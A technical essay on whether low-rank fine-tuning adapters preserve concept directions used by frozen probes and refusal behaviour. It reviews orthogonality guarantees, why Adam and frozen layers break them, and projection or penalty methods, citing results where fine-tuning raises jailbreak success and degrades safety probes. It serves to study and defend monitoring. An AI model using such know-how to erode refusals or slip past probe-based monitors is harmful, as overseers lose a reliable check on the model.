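Testing a frozen probe directly requires a trained adapter, so knowing before training that a concept direction w is safe would save compute. It might be safe because the update has low rank, and a small write subspace should be nearly orthogonal to almost any direction picked beforehand. An exact theorem supports part of this argument, but it covers one matrix at a time and requires the trained matrix B.

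### The guarantee for one matrix

Write s for α/r, and suppose the input x to the adapted matrix stays the same. The reading along w at the matrix's output then changes by

w·(W + sBA)x − w·Wx = s (Bᵀw)·(Ax)

If w is orthogonal to every column of B, then Bᵀw = 0, so the change is zero for every input x.

The proof holds for any training data and any size of update. In the earlier rank-one example, b was (3, −1), and w = (1, 3) is orthogonal to it. Adding (12, −4) changes the reading along w by 12 − 12 = 0, as would adding any other multiple of b. The converse also holds if the rows of A are independent. Ax can then be any list of r numbers, so if Bᵀw is not zero, the update will change the reading for some input.

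If w is only nearly orthogonal to the write subspace, the guarantee becomes a bound. Let c be the cosine between the unit vector w and its projection onto the write subspace. The reading can then change by at most

c × spike strength × length of x

This guarantee depends only on the final B. In *DevFD*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) train a sequence of adapters to detect new kinds of forged faces, with a penalty that pushes each adapter's read subspace away from the earlier ones. They argue that the subspaces must be orthogonal throughout training, because early gradient steps could otherwise damage what the model has learned. But the tuned matrix contains only the final product BA, so an adapter that violates the condition during training does no harm at that matrix if it satisfies the condition at the end. The penalty encourages orthogonality but does not enforce it, which may better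 explain any forgetting that remains.

### The guarantee for some inputs

On the read side, if x is orthogonal to every row of A, then Ax = 0 and the update adds nothing at all. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, express the size of the update's response through its singular values σⱼ and input axes vⱼ:

‖ΔWx‖² = Σ σⱼ² (vⱼ·x)²

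The response is zero only if x is orthogonal to all the input axes with non-zero singular values. For inputs that meet this condition, every concept direction is protected. The write-side condition protects only one direction, but it does so for all inputs.

The read-side guarantee extends through the whole network. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) states a lemma of this kind for models that learn tasks one after another. If the update at each layer gives zero for every input the old data produced there, the network's outputs on that data stay the same. The first layer's output doesn't change, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the network. For an adapter, the condition must hold at every adapted matrix and for every token of the text. Every probe, at any layer, then gives the same reading on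 that text as before. The guarantee doesn't cover steering, because a steering vector changes the activations, which may then no longer be orthogonal to the rows of A.

Few texts are likely to meet this condition. A random input almost always has some component in the read subspace, and the condition requires that component to be exactly zero at every adapted matrix. Texts related to the adapter's training task are probably further from meeting it than random inputs. Qiu and colleagues used the read subspaces of image-generation adapters to discover what the adapters were trained to produce. They found that prompts whose encodings align with the leading input axes are much more likely to produce the adapter's distinctive images. If language adapters behave similarly, a probe for a concept close to the training task will mostly be run on texts to which the adapter responds strongly.

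### What a random update would reach

Standard LoRA learns B, so Bᵀw is unknown before training, unlike in methods that fix the write subspace beforehand. One can only calculate what to expect from a random subspace. A random 16-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains on average 16/4,096, or 0.4%, of a direction's squared length, and usually between 0.1% and 0.7%.

An adapter usually modifies many matrices, and their write subspaces add up. A model with 32 layers has 64 matrices that write directly to the residual stream, two in each layer.

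| Rank | Share of a direction inside one write subspace | Dimensions all 64 can span together | Share inside the combined span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 256 | 6% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 512 | 13% |
| 16 | 0.4% | 1,024 | 25% |
| 32 | 0.8% | 2,048 | 50% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 4,096 | 100% |

The shares are fractions of squared length and assume random subspaces. At rank 64, the write subspaces together can span the whole residual stream, leaving no direction orthogonal to all of them. A probe halfway through the model is affected by only half of these matrices, which at rank 64 span at most 2,048 dimensions. The count leaves out adapters on the query, key, value and other matrices that affect the stream indirectly.

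The combined span can be large even if the reading changes little. Suppose each of the 64 matrices adds a vector of length 10 in a random direction. A typical vector then moves the reading along w by 10/64, or about 0.16. If the signs vary at random, the contributions partly cancel and the total is typically about 1.25. If they all have the same sign, the total is 10. Training could easily produce matching signs, since all the matrices receive gradients from the same loss.

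Low rank also doesn't reduce the average effect of an update of a given size. For any set of 4,096 perpendicular output directions, the squared sizes of the update along each direction add up to its total squared size. The average share per direction is therefore 1/4,096, whether the update has rank 1 or rank 4,096. A low-rank update can be zero along more directions, but it is then larger along the others.

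### Trained updates are not random

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, examine the same argument for the safety behaviour of fine-tuned models. In the space of all n parameters, safety is sensitive mostly to changes within a d-dimensional subspace. A random update has about d/n of its squared length in that subspace, which is negligible for a large model. They treat this as a null model and contrast it with earlier experiments in which harmless instruction data weakened refusals within five gradient steps. They conclude that the expected orthogonality gives "false reassurance".

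Their explanation is that an update can start orthogonal to the sensitive subspace and then turn towards it. Two parameters are enough to show how. Let p be harmless and q sensitive, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −p − pq

At the start, the gradient is (−1, 0), so training moves only p. But the gradient for q is −p, so q starts to move as soon as p is positive. Under continuous gradient descent, p reaches 0.10 at time 0.1, while q reaches only 0.005. By time 1, p is 1.18 and q is 0.54. At first, q, the sensitive parameter, grows with the square of time. If the damage is proportional to q², it initially grows with the fourth power of time.

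Springer and colleagues prove a fourth-power law of this kind for early training. They call the decline structurally inevitable, but their proof assumes that the loss has the necessary curvature, which they say takes too much computation to measure in a real model. The theorem therefore shows how initial orthogonality can fail, but not how often it does.

The same problem applies to a concept direction. Even if the error vectors that determine which directions the first step writes to are all orthogonal to w in the original model, they change as the model changes and may not stay orthogonal to w.

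Springer and colleagues also tested whether overlap predicts harm. They fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets and rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests. They scored how far each weight change lay along the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the datasets that made the models more harmful from the benign ones, with one exception. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. They suggest that intruder dimensions make the original sensitive directions less relevant, but did not test this. The score uses the final weight change, so it can't predict harm before training.

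### Does an adapter ignore directions missing from its training data?

Another argument relies on the training data instead of chance. For one training example with input x and error vector g, the gradient for W is g xᵀ. Zhang and colleagues show in their paper on face forgeries that each row of this matrix is a multiple of x. With plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning, every row of the total weight change is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. If z is orthogonal to all those inputs, multiplying the weight change by z gives zero, so the tuned matrix gives the same output for z as before.

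This is correct, but real training data leaves few such directions. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) notes that the inputs to a layer may have no null space, meaning that no direction is orthogonal to all of them. In a layer with 4,096 input dimensions, 4,096 linearly independent token activations are enough to eliminate the null space, and a few long documents could supply them. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity* likewise describes an exact null space as unrealistic to expect, and covers methods that use directions in which the inputs are small but not zero.

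The argument is even weaker for LoRA because A starts at random values. Plain gradient descent never changes the part of those values that is orthogonal to the data, and that part starts to affect the output once B is nonzero.

In the earlier training example, two steps on the input x = (2, 5, 1) changed a from (1, 0, 2) to (1.8, 2, 2.4) and brought b to (0.8, −2.4). The input z = (1, 0, −2) is orthogonal to x, so full fine-tuning would have left its output unchanged. But a·z is still −3, as it was before training, so the adapter adds −3b = (−2.4, 7.2). For inputs of equal length, the adapter's response along z is almost half its response along x, even though the training data contained nothing along z.

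How much of A's random initialization remains depends on the run. The initialization may still make up most of A in the early epochs of Subedi and colleagues' BERT runs, but would be only about a sixth of A's final length in their Llama runs.

Weight decay, which shrinks the trained parameters a little at each step, could in principle remove the random part. In their study of linear classifiers, Xu and colleagues penalize the squared sizes of A and B and derive the optimal adapter, whose rows lie entirely in the span of the fine-tuning inputs. They prove this for nearly orthogonal data, but a simpler argument covers the general case. Deleting the part of A orthogonal to the training inputs lowers the penalty without changing any output on the training data, so the optimum can't contain such a part.

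Ordinary training stops far from that optimum. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.01, weight decay shrinks A by two parts in a million per step, so 1,000 steps remove about 0.2% of its random initialization.

### What Adam does to orthogonality

Most practitioners train adapters with Adam or its variant AdamW, and the span argument fails for both optimizers, even in full fine-tuning. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This makes the steps roughly equal in size across parameters, so the overall update no longer points along the gradient.

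In the example, the first non-zero gradient for a is −4x, or (−8, −20, −4). Plain gradient descent moves a along (2, 5, 1), but Adam moves it along (1, 1, 1). This direction is not orthogonal to z, so training now changes a·z. On the write side, the first gradient for b is (−4, 12), which is orthogonal to w = (3, 1), but Adam moves b along (1, −1), whose inner product with w is 2. The adapter then writes along w.

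Input coordinates that are weak in the training data get little protection too. The third coordinate of x is only a fifth as large as the second, but Adam moves the adapter equally far in both. If other texts have large activations in the third coordinate, the adapter will respond strongly to them.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, measured a related effect. Many methods protect old knowledge by multiplying the gradient along certain directions by 1 − α, where α here is the strength of the protection. Adam's denominator then shrinks by the same factor, so the step per unit of gradient grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α) and cancels the protection. At α = 0.5, they predicted a twofold increase and measured a 2.14-fold one in a 256-million-parameter model.

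Their analysis is exact only for directions that coincide with a single parameter, and in practice some protection remained. When the model learned eight kinds of text in sequence, their measure of forgetting was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 when they passed protected gradients to Adam, and 9.1 when they also computed Adam's denominator from the original gradients. They also report that the problem recurs with LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model.

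*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) found that passing projected gradients to Adam did not keep the updates orthogonal and led to severe forgetting in agents that learned one game after another. It solves this by projecting Adam's output instead. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) projects before Adam, so it does not claim exact preservation.

### Wedin's theorem

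Wedin's theorem is a classical result that limits how far an update can rotate a matrix's leading singular vectors. Suppose the k-th and next singular values of W differ by a gap δ, and the update has spike strength θ. As long as θ is smaller than δ, the largest angle φ between the old and new subspaces of the top k output axes satisfies

sin φ ≤ θ/(δ − θ)

Suppose the tenth singular value is 10 and the eleventh is 8, so the gap is 2. An update of strength 0.5 can rotate the top-10 subspace by at most about 19 degrees, because the sine of the angle is at most 0.5/(2 − 0.5), or one third. At strength 0.9, the limit is about 55 degrees. At strength 1, half the gap, the limit reaches 90 degrees, so the bound no longer excludes any rotation.

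The limit cannot be raised above half the gap, because an update that lowers the tenth singular value by slightly more than 1 and raises the eleventh by the same amount swaps their order. One of the new top 10 axes is then perpendicular to all of the old top 10.

Xie and Alanwar checked whether trained adapters stay below half the gap. They had decided beforehand that the theorem would be useful if at least 30% of the matrices met this condition, but none did in any of their 9,840 scans. The gaps between the top singular values of real language models are far too small. The gaps in the Gaussian matrix from the discussion of intruder thresholds are also so small that Wedin's bound becomes useless at a strength hundreds of times smaller than the one at which an intruder appears.

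Wedin's theorem allows for the most damaging update of a given strength, and a trained update may be much less harmful, so the failed condition does not show that the singular vectors rotated. Whether the condition holds also does not determine what happens to a concept direction. If w is orthogonal to the columns of B, the one-matrix guarantee holds however far the singular vectors rotate. An adapter can also satisfy Wedin's condition and still add a fixed vector along w that pushes every reading past the probe's threshold.

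### Why bounds through later layers are loose

One could extend a guarantee about one matrix to a probe several layers later by bounding how much the layers in between amplify a change. A function has Lipschitz bound K if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than K times that distance. If the adapter changes the residual stream by at most 0.1 and the layers in between together have K = 5, the probe's reading along a unit vector can change by at most 0.5.

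Standard self-attention has no finite K that covers all inputs. Attention scores are products of activations, so a small change can shift the attention weights more when the activations are larger. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that every known upper bound therefore requires a limit on input size. Even where a finite K exists, *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that computing the smallest valid one for a network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

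Researchers usually settle for bounding each component and multiplying the bounds. A component that adds its output to the stream has a bound of 1 + L, where L bounds the component itself. With 64 such components, the product is about 450 if L = 0.1 and 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion, if L = 1.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) show how large these numbers get in practice. They kept the weights of a 145-million-parameter transformer under strict limits throughout training and removed layer normalisation. A model with a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The largest activation in that model over 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the bound did not indicate how the model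 behaved on real text.

The product of the layers' bounds is loose because it is reached only when each layer's most amplified output is also the next layer's most amplified input. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged.

A Lipschitz bound also depends only on the length of a change, not its direction. A change orthogonal to w gets the same bound as one of the same length along w, so knowing that the adapter writes orthogonally to the concept doesn't improve the bound at later layers. The Jacobians discussed earlier account for direction, but they hold only for small changes, so they can't provide a guarantee.

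### What to check before and after training

Before training, one can estimate the risk that standard LoRA will disturb a direction, but can't rule it out. The most specific check is to run a batch of fine-tuning data through the original model and compute the inner products of w with the error vectors at each writing matrix. Large values suggest that the adapter will start writing along w immediately. Small values give little assurance, because the error vectors change during training and Adam's updates don't follow them exactly.

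| Stage | What to compute | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Rank, width and number of adapted matrices | Overlap expected by chance |
| Before training | Singular values of W | Strength at which an intruder is likely |
| Before training | Inner products of w with the error vectors | Whether early steps tend to write along w |
| After training, from the weights | Bᵀw for each matrix that writes to the stream | Whether the one-matrix guarantee holds |
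| After training, from the weights | Length of wᵀΔW | Largest possible change in the reading per unit of input length |
| After training, on activations | Ax for the texts of interest | Whether the adapter responds to them |
| After training, on activations | w·h at the probe's layer, in both models | Whether the reading and the old classification survive |
| After training, by running the model | Behaviour with the steering vector added | Whether steering survives |

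Forecasting intruders also requires an estimate of the update's final strength. Xie and Alanwar have not tested whether an estimate from one family of models holds for another.

After training, the length of wᵀΔW is the most useful weight-based measure because it combines the overlap with the size of the update. For a square matrix of width 4,096, the length expected by chance is the update's total size divided by 64. If the total size is 4, the expected length is about 0.06. A length of 0.6 would mean that the update writes along w about ten times as strongly as expected by chance, so it makes sense to check that matrix first.

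Whether the probe still works depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If the reading can change by up to 0.6 per unit of input length, an input of length 50 could change it by 30, but only if the input points in the most sensitive direction. Ordinary text might change it by 1 or by 20. Finding out requires running labelled texts through both models and comparing the readings at the probe's layer, where the effects of all the adapted matrices and frozen layers have already combined. The same run gives the false-alarm rate at the old threshold.

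## Can an adapter be trained so that it leaves a chosen direction alone?

Standard LoRA learns B, so no one can promise before training that the update will leave a concept direction w alone. A small change to the form of the update makes that promise possible for one matrix. If w has length 1, one can replace sBA with

s (I − wwᵀ) BA

The extra factor removes the part of each addition that lies along w. Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and the adapter would add (5, 0) to the output without the factor. The inner product of this addition with w is 3, so the factor subtracts 3w = (1.8, 2.4). The remaining addition is (3.2, −2.4), which doesn't change the reading. Because the projection is part of the model, the one-matrix guarantee holds at every training step, whatever values A and B take. If one projected only the gradients, Adam's updates could break the guarantee.

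This constraint removes one of the adapter's several thousand output dimensions. Most published methods use projections to protect something broader than a single direction, such as a matrix's top singular vectors or its outputs on certain texts.

### Protecting the top singular directions

Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, assume that the directions with the largest singular values hold most of what a model learned in pretraining, so they keep the adapter away from the top k of them. Let the columns of U_k and V_k be the top k output and input axes of W. A natural first attempt is to project only the output side:

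ΔW = (I − U_kU_kᵀ) BA

This update never adds anything along the top output axes, but it can still change the top singular vectors. For example, suppose a 2 by 2 matrix W multiplies axis 1 by 3 and leaves axis 2 unchanged. Its top singular value is 3, and the corresponding input and output singular vectors both lie along axis 1. An update that multiplies the input's axis 1 component by 4 and adds the result to the output along axis 2 satisfies the constraint. The input (1, 0), which W maps to (3, 0), now maps to (3, 4). The top singular value rises to about 5.06, and its output axis turns by about 54 degrees.

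The update could do this because it read the top input axis. OPLoRA therefore projects the input side as well:

ΔW = (I − U_kU_kᵀ) BA (I − V_kV_kᵀ)

The proof is short. For any i up to k, the right-hand projection sends vᵢ to zero, so ΔWvᵢ = 0 and

(W + ΔW)vᵢ = Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ

The left-hand projection sends uᵢ to zero, so ΔWᵀuᵢ = 0 and

(W + ΔW)ᵀuᵢ = Wᵀuᵢ = σᵢvᵢ

Unit vectors that satisfy both equations are, by definition, singular vectors with singular value σᵢ, so each protected singular value and its two vectors stay exactly the same. Xiong and Xie also write the result as U_kᵀ(W + ΔW)V_k = Σ_k and call this equivalent, but it is weaker, because the one-sided update above also satisfies it.

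The protected vectors may not stay at the top of the list. In the 2 by 2 example, the two-sided projection still allows an update that reads and writes axis 2. If that update has strength 4, axis 2's singular value becomes 5, which is larger than the protected axis's 3. In a larger matrix, an intruder dimension could overtake the protected vectors in the same way.

If a concept direction lies in the span of U_k, projecting only the output side is enough to keep its reading unchanged at that matrix's output. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has only about 3% of its squared length in the span of the top 128 axes, so OPLoRA would not protect most of it from changes by the adapter.

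Xiong and Xie trained LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three kinds of data and tested each model on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. These are average scores for k = 128:

| Training data and model | New task, LoRA | New task, OPLoRA | Unrelated tests, LoRA | Unrelated tests, OPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-2 | 66.9 | 67.7 | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| Commonsense, Qwen2.5 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 49.5 | 49.9 |
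| Mathematics, LLaMA-2 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 49.6 | 51.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 | 64.1 | 65.2 | 61.0 | 61.8 |
| Code, LLaMA-2 | 34.0 | 35.1 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| Code, Qwen2.5 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 60.7 |

The projection did not hurt performance on the new task in any of the six settings. In the run Xiong and Xie timed, it lengthened training by about 19%, from 5 hours 13 minutes to 6 hours 12 minutes. The gains on unrelated tests are small, and only one exceeds a point. Xiong and Xie don't give the original models' scores on these tests, so it is unclear how much the models forgot under ordinary LoRA. With k = 16, LLaMA-2's scores on the three unrelated tests after commonsense training match those from ordinary LoRA to the last digit, which is odd for two separately trained models.

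The guarantee is also slightly inexact in practice because they compute the singular vectors with a fast approximation. In the one matrix they report, 0.3% of the update's squared size, or about 5% of its size, remained in the protected output subspace at k = 128. They didn't test any probes.

### Protecting responses to chosen texts

In *LoRA-Null*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) choose the read subspace so that the adapter barely responds to texts the model should handle as before. They run 256 examples from NQ Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, through the original model and collect the inputs x to each matrix. They then average xxᵀ over these inputs to get an uncentered covariance matrix. Each of its eigenvectors is an input direction, and the eigenvalue is the average squared activation along it. They initialize A with the r directions that have the smallest eigenvalues. One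 version of the method then trains both A and B, and the other freezes A and trains only B.

If those eigenvalues were zero, the frozen version would give exactly the same outputs on the sampled texts, whatever B became. Because they are only small, the guarantee is approximate, and it covers only inputs like those in the sample. Suppose sampled activations typically have a component of 0.1 along a, and the trained adapter adds 2b for each unit of a·x. It adds about 0.2b on sampled texts, but it would add 10b on a different kind of text with a component of 5. Training can make this worse if the new task's texts also have small components along a, because B has to grow large to affect them at all, and a large B amplifies the response to unusual inputs.

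After mathematics training, LLaMA-2-7B's score on NQ Open fell from 18.8 to 1.2 with ordinary LoRA and to 9.7 with the frozen version at rank 235. The frozen version lost almost half the score even though its sample came from NQ Open. Small changes accumulating over many layers could explain this loss. The test also requires an exact match, so a new answer format could lower the score without any loss of knowledge. On a second question set, TriviaQA, the score fell by only 1.3 points.

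The frozen version scored 45.0% on the mathematics test GSM8K, compared with 43.0% for LoRA with the same number of trained parameters. At rank 128, the frozen version trained about half as many parameters and scored 39.7%.

In Xiong and Xie's experiments, LoRA-Null scored lower on code than ordinary LoRA after commonsense training. It scored 9.8% against LoRA's 20.2% with LLaMA-2, and 19.8% against 58.6% with Qwen2.5. Code may have been too unlike the texts used for the estimate, but Xiong and Xie don't say which texts those were.

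*Null-LoRA* (2025) needs no sample texts because it takes its frozen factors from the null space of the pretrained weights. Many matrices have only a small null space. In BLIP, a model for images and text, the linear layers are on average only 5% short of full rank.

Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, also consider what the new task needs. They collect each matrix's outputs on 256 examples of the new task and 256 examples of the knowledge or behaviour to preserve, and compute

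(1 − β) Cov₊ − β Cov₋

where Cov₊ comes from the new task, Cov₋ comes from the examples to preserve, and β is between 0 and 1. The top r eigenvectors become the adapter's initial write directions. Suppose the new task's outputs have average squares of 9 and 4 along two axes, and the outputs to preserve have 8 and 0. With β = 0, axis 1 scores highest. With β = 0.5, axis 1 scores 0.5 and axis 2 scores 2, so the adapter starts on axis 2.

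In their hardest safety test, Luo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics data in which 1% of the examples were harmful questions with answers. They asked the trained model 330 other harmful questions. With β = 0.9, 1.2% of its answers received the worst harmfulness rating, the same share as for the original model, and the trained model scored 45.3% on GSM8K. Ordinary LoRA was equally safe at the same learning rate but scored 31.7%. Raising LoRA's learning rate increased its score to 41.9%, but 41.5% of its answers then received the worst harmfulness rating.

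These are strong results, though each comes from a single training run. SC-LoRA gives no exact guarantee, because both factors can leave the starting subspace, as they can in PiSSA and MiLoRA. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't strongly constrain later updates, and point to NQ Open, where the score fell from 18.9 to 10.6 even with β = 0.8. They measured preservation by the model's answers and didn't use probes.

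*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) starts with a test of frozen probes. The researchers trained a linear probe at each attention layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat to distinguish harmful prompts with safe replies from benign ones. After ordinary LoRA training, the accuracy of the unchanged probes fell by more than 10% at every layer. The probes kept their old threshold, so a general shift in their readings could account for some of this drop.

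Li and colleagues collect each matrix's outputs on about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies, find the top singular vectors of those outputs, and project the adapter's output away from them throughout training. For every input, including inputs unlike the sample, the adapter then leaves the matrix's output along any direction in the span of these vectors exactly unchanged. They report results on new tasks comparable to or better than those of other adapter methods.

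However, the largest components of the outputs may not be the ones that separate harmful prompts from benign ones. Suppose a matrix's outputs are near (10, 1) for harmful prompts and near (10, −1) for benign ones. The two classes differ only along the second axis, so that axis is the concept direction, but the top singular vector of the harmful outputs is about (0.995, 0.0995). Protecting only that vector protects about 1% of the concept direction's squared length. Adding the probe's direction to the protected set would fix this.

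Protecting too much can make the new task harder to learn. Liu (2026), in *MLoRA*, argues that strict avoidance of old directions discards capacity that old and new tasks could share. For image classifiers that learn tasks in sequence, Liu scores each input direction v by

‖X_new v‖² / (‖X_old v‖² + ε)

where the rows of X_new and X_old are activations from the new and earlier tasks, and v has length 1. The method freezes A in the subspace with the highest scores. An old direction can still qualify if the new task uses it strongly enough, so the adapter may respond to old inputs. Liu's method had the highest average accuracy on 15 of 16 measures, but part of its advantage may come from a different optimizer step that spreads each update over more directions.

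### Restricting where the adapter can write

Instead of excluding some directions, one can list the only directions the adapter may use. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, write the update as

ΔW = UCA

where the columns of U are frozen perpendicular unit vectors, and training changes only C and A. If w is perpendicular to every column of U, the one-matrix guarantee holds before training starts.

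They compared several choices of U on GSM8K. One was random, and another used the directions along which the original model's activations vary most. For a third, they trained an ordinary adapter for a while, froze the subspace it had learned to write to, and continued training inside it.

| Write subspace | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 32.4% | 48.4% |
| Unrestricted LoRA | 61.3% | 61.9% |
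| Random, fixed in advance | 32.4% | 50.2% |
| Main activation directions, fixed in advance | 27.3% | 50.2% |
| Learned, then frozen | 56.6% | 63.7% |

Fixing the subspace in advance gives the earliest guarantee, but on this task it prevented almost all learning. The learned subspace worked much better. It becomes known only partway through training, but one could remove w from it then.

The useful part of a trained write was also small. Sato and colleagues kept only the top 2, 4 or 8 learned directions in each adapted matrix and continued training. On three mathematics benchmarks and both models, keeping 8 never scored higher than the better of 2 and 4. The differences were often only a point or two on about 256 test questions, so the safest interpretation is that two directions did about as well as eight. They also ranked directions across all the matrices together, and on Qwen the best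 32 reached 55.3% on GSM8K, compared with 32.0% for 32 random ones.

This sparsity suggests that protecting a concept direction will usually have little effect on accuracy. When Sato and colleagues removed a random subspace from the output space of a trained Qwen adapter, without retraining, accuracy was 61.7%, about the same as before. But removing the single most important direction from one query matrix lowered accuracy by 14 points. If the new task relies on the concept a researcher wants to protect, w may overlap with one of the few directions that accuracy depends on.

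The experiments used two seeds and adapted only four late layers of each model, so they don't show whether writes in early layers are equally sparse. They measured task accuracy but not whether a frozen probe still worked.

### Penalties on movement

A penalty makes movement along a protected direction costly without forbidding it. Suppose the task loss falls by g for each unit an adapter moves along the direction, and the penalty is λ times the squared distance. The best distance is then

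g / (2λ)

A larger λ makes this smaller, but it is zero only if the task doesn't pull along that direction at all.

In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) weight such a penalty by the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the loss is to changes along each direction. In their two-dimensional example, the penalty for moving by Δ₁ and Δ₂ is 9Δ₁² + Δ₂². If the task gradient is equally large along both axes, the adapter moves a ninth as far along the first, more sensitive axis. If the gradient is nine times as large along that axis, the adapter moves equally far along both. Das and colleagues claim that their method reduces the loss of safe behaviour, measured by refusals and toxicity, by up to 50% without harming performance on the new task.

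*CSULoRA* (2026) corrects the adapter after training. It estimates a safety-aligned subspace from the difference between a safety-trained model and its base version, leaves the part of the adapter inside that subspace unchanged, and shrinks the rest. This does not keep the original model's reading along any direction exactly the same.

### The refusal direction during training

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked one concept direction through training and then penalised changes to its reading. They applied rank-8 LoRA to the query, key, value and output matrices of the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The training data combined 6,659 reasoning examples with 10,000 general dialogues, and ordinary training lasted 10 epochs.

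The refusal direction at each layer was the mean difference in last-token activations between malicious and benign instructions. Recomputing it at several checkpoints and measuring its cosine with the original showed that it drifted throughout training in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. The drift tended to increase with depth in the Llama models and was strongest in the middle layers of Qwen, though it was also large in the late layers of every model.

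Tsatsos's results show that a fixed probe can keep working when the mean difference rotates. Du and colleagues didn't test a fixed probe, so their drift measurements don't show that one would have failed.

Their method, ProCon, is more closely related to fixed probes. It records the original reading r·x at each layer and each token of the training replies, where r is the original refusal direction, and adds to the loss

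α Σ |r·x_now − r·x_original|

with the sum taken over layers and tokens. Here α is the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to activations, so it includes changes that arrive through frozen layers, which projections of the weights miss. It doesn't guarantee any reading exactly, and it applies only to the training texts.

A light penalty throughout training left task accuracy about the same but gave limited protection. The models were better protected under a strong penalty, but they learned less. Du and colleagues therefore tried a strong penalty for the first few epochs and then ordinary training. They tested the models with six sets of attacks meant to elicit harmful answers. Each cell below gives the average share of attacks that succeeded, then accuracy on 500 reasoning problems.

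| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1%, 41.6% | 5.7%, 73.6% | 18.9%, 63.4% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 61.2%, 66.0% | 71.3%, 76.6% | 69.1%, 75.0% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8%, 66.2% | 62.7%, 76.4% | 36.3%, 74.8% |
| Strong penalty at first | 20.5%, 66.4% | 37.9%, 77.0% | 33.5%, 75.6% |
| Strong penalty at first, plus safety data | 12.9%, 67.0% | 9.2%, 76.2% | 17.6%, 76.0% |

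The early penalty cut successful attacks by about half or more in every model without lowering task accuracy, and the refusal direction drifted less. Its main drawback was longer training, with about 4 extra epochs for the Llama models and 16 for Qwen. Du and colleagues found that extra epochs of ordinary training made safety worse, so the longer schedule doesn't explain the benefit.

The last row adds 1,000 safety examples. Without the penalty, those examples lowered the attack success rate on Llama-2 only to 35.3%, so the penalty still contributed a lot. The safety examples may help because ordinary training data contains few malicious instructions. A penalty applied only to benign texts can hold the readings on those texts steady while the readings on malicious texts move.

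Applying the light penalty only at the last layer worked less well in all three models. On Llama-2, 48.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 28.8% when the penalty covered every layer.

Du and colleagues conclude that drift of the refusal direction is one of the main causes of the loss of safety. Their results fit this explanation, but any penalty on the activations may also limit how much the model changes overall, and Du and colleagues don't report a control that penalises an unrelated direction equally strongly.

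### From protected weights to a protected reading

The singular vectors that OPLoRA preserves may not be concept directions. For example, if it protects axis 1 and the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8), an allowed update that adds 5 along axis 2 raises the reading along the concept direction by 4. Projecting the concept direction out of the update removes this problem, but only for matrices that write to the residual stream. Adapters on query and key matrices can still change the reading by changing the attention weights.

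Later frozen layers can also turn a permitted change into movement along w, as in the earlier example where a ReLU layer copied a change from axis 2 to axis 1. Placing every adapter after the layer where a probe reads protects the probe from both effects. The activations it reads then don't depend on the adapter, so its reading on the same text doesn't change. The earlier layers can't be adapted, however, and how much this limits performance depends on the task. Sato and colleagues nearly doubled Qwen's GSM8K score with unrestricted adapters in only four late layers. This placement doesn't protect steering, because the effect of steering depends on the later layers that the adapter changes.
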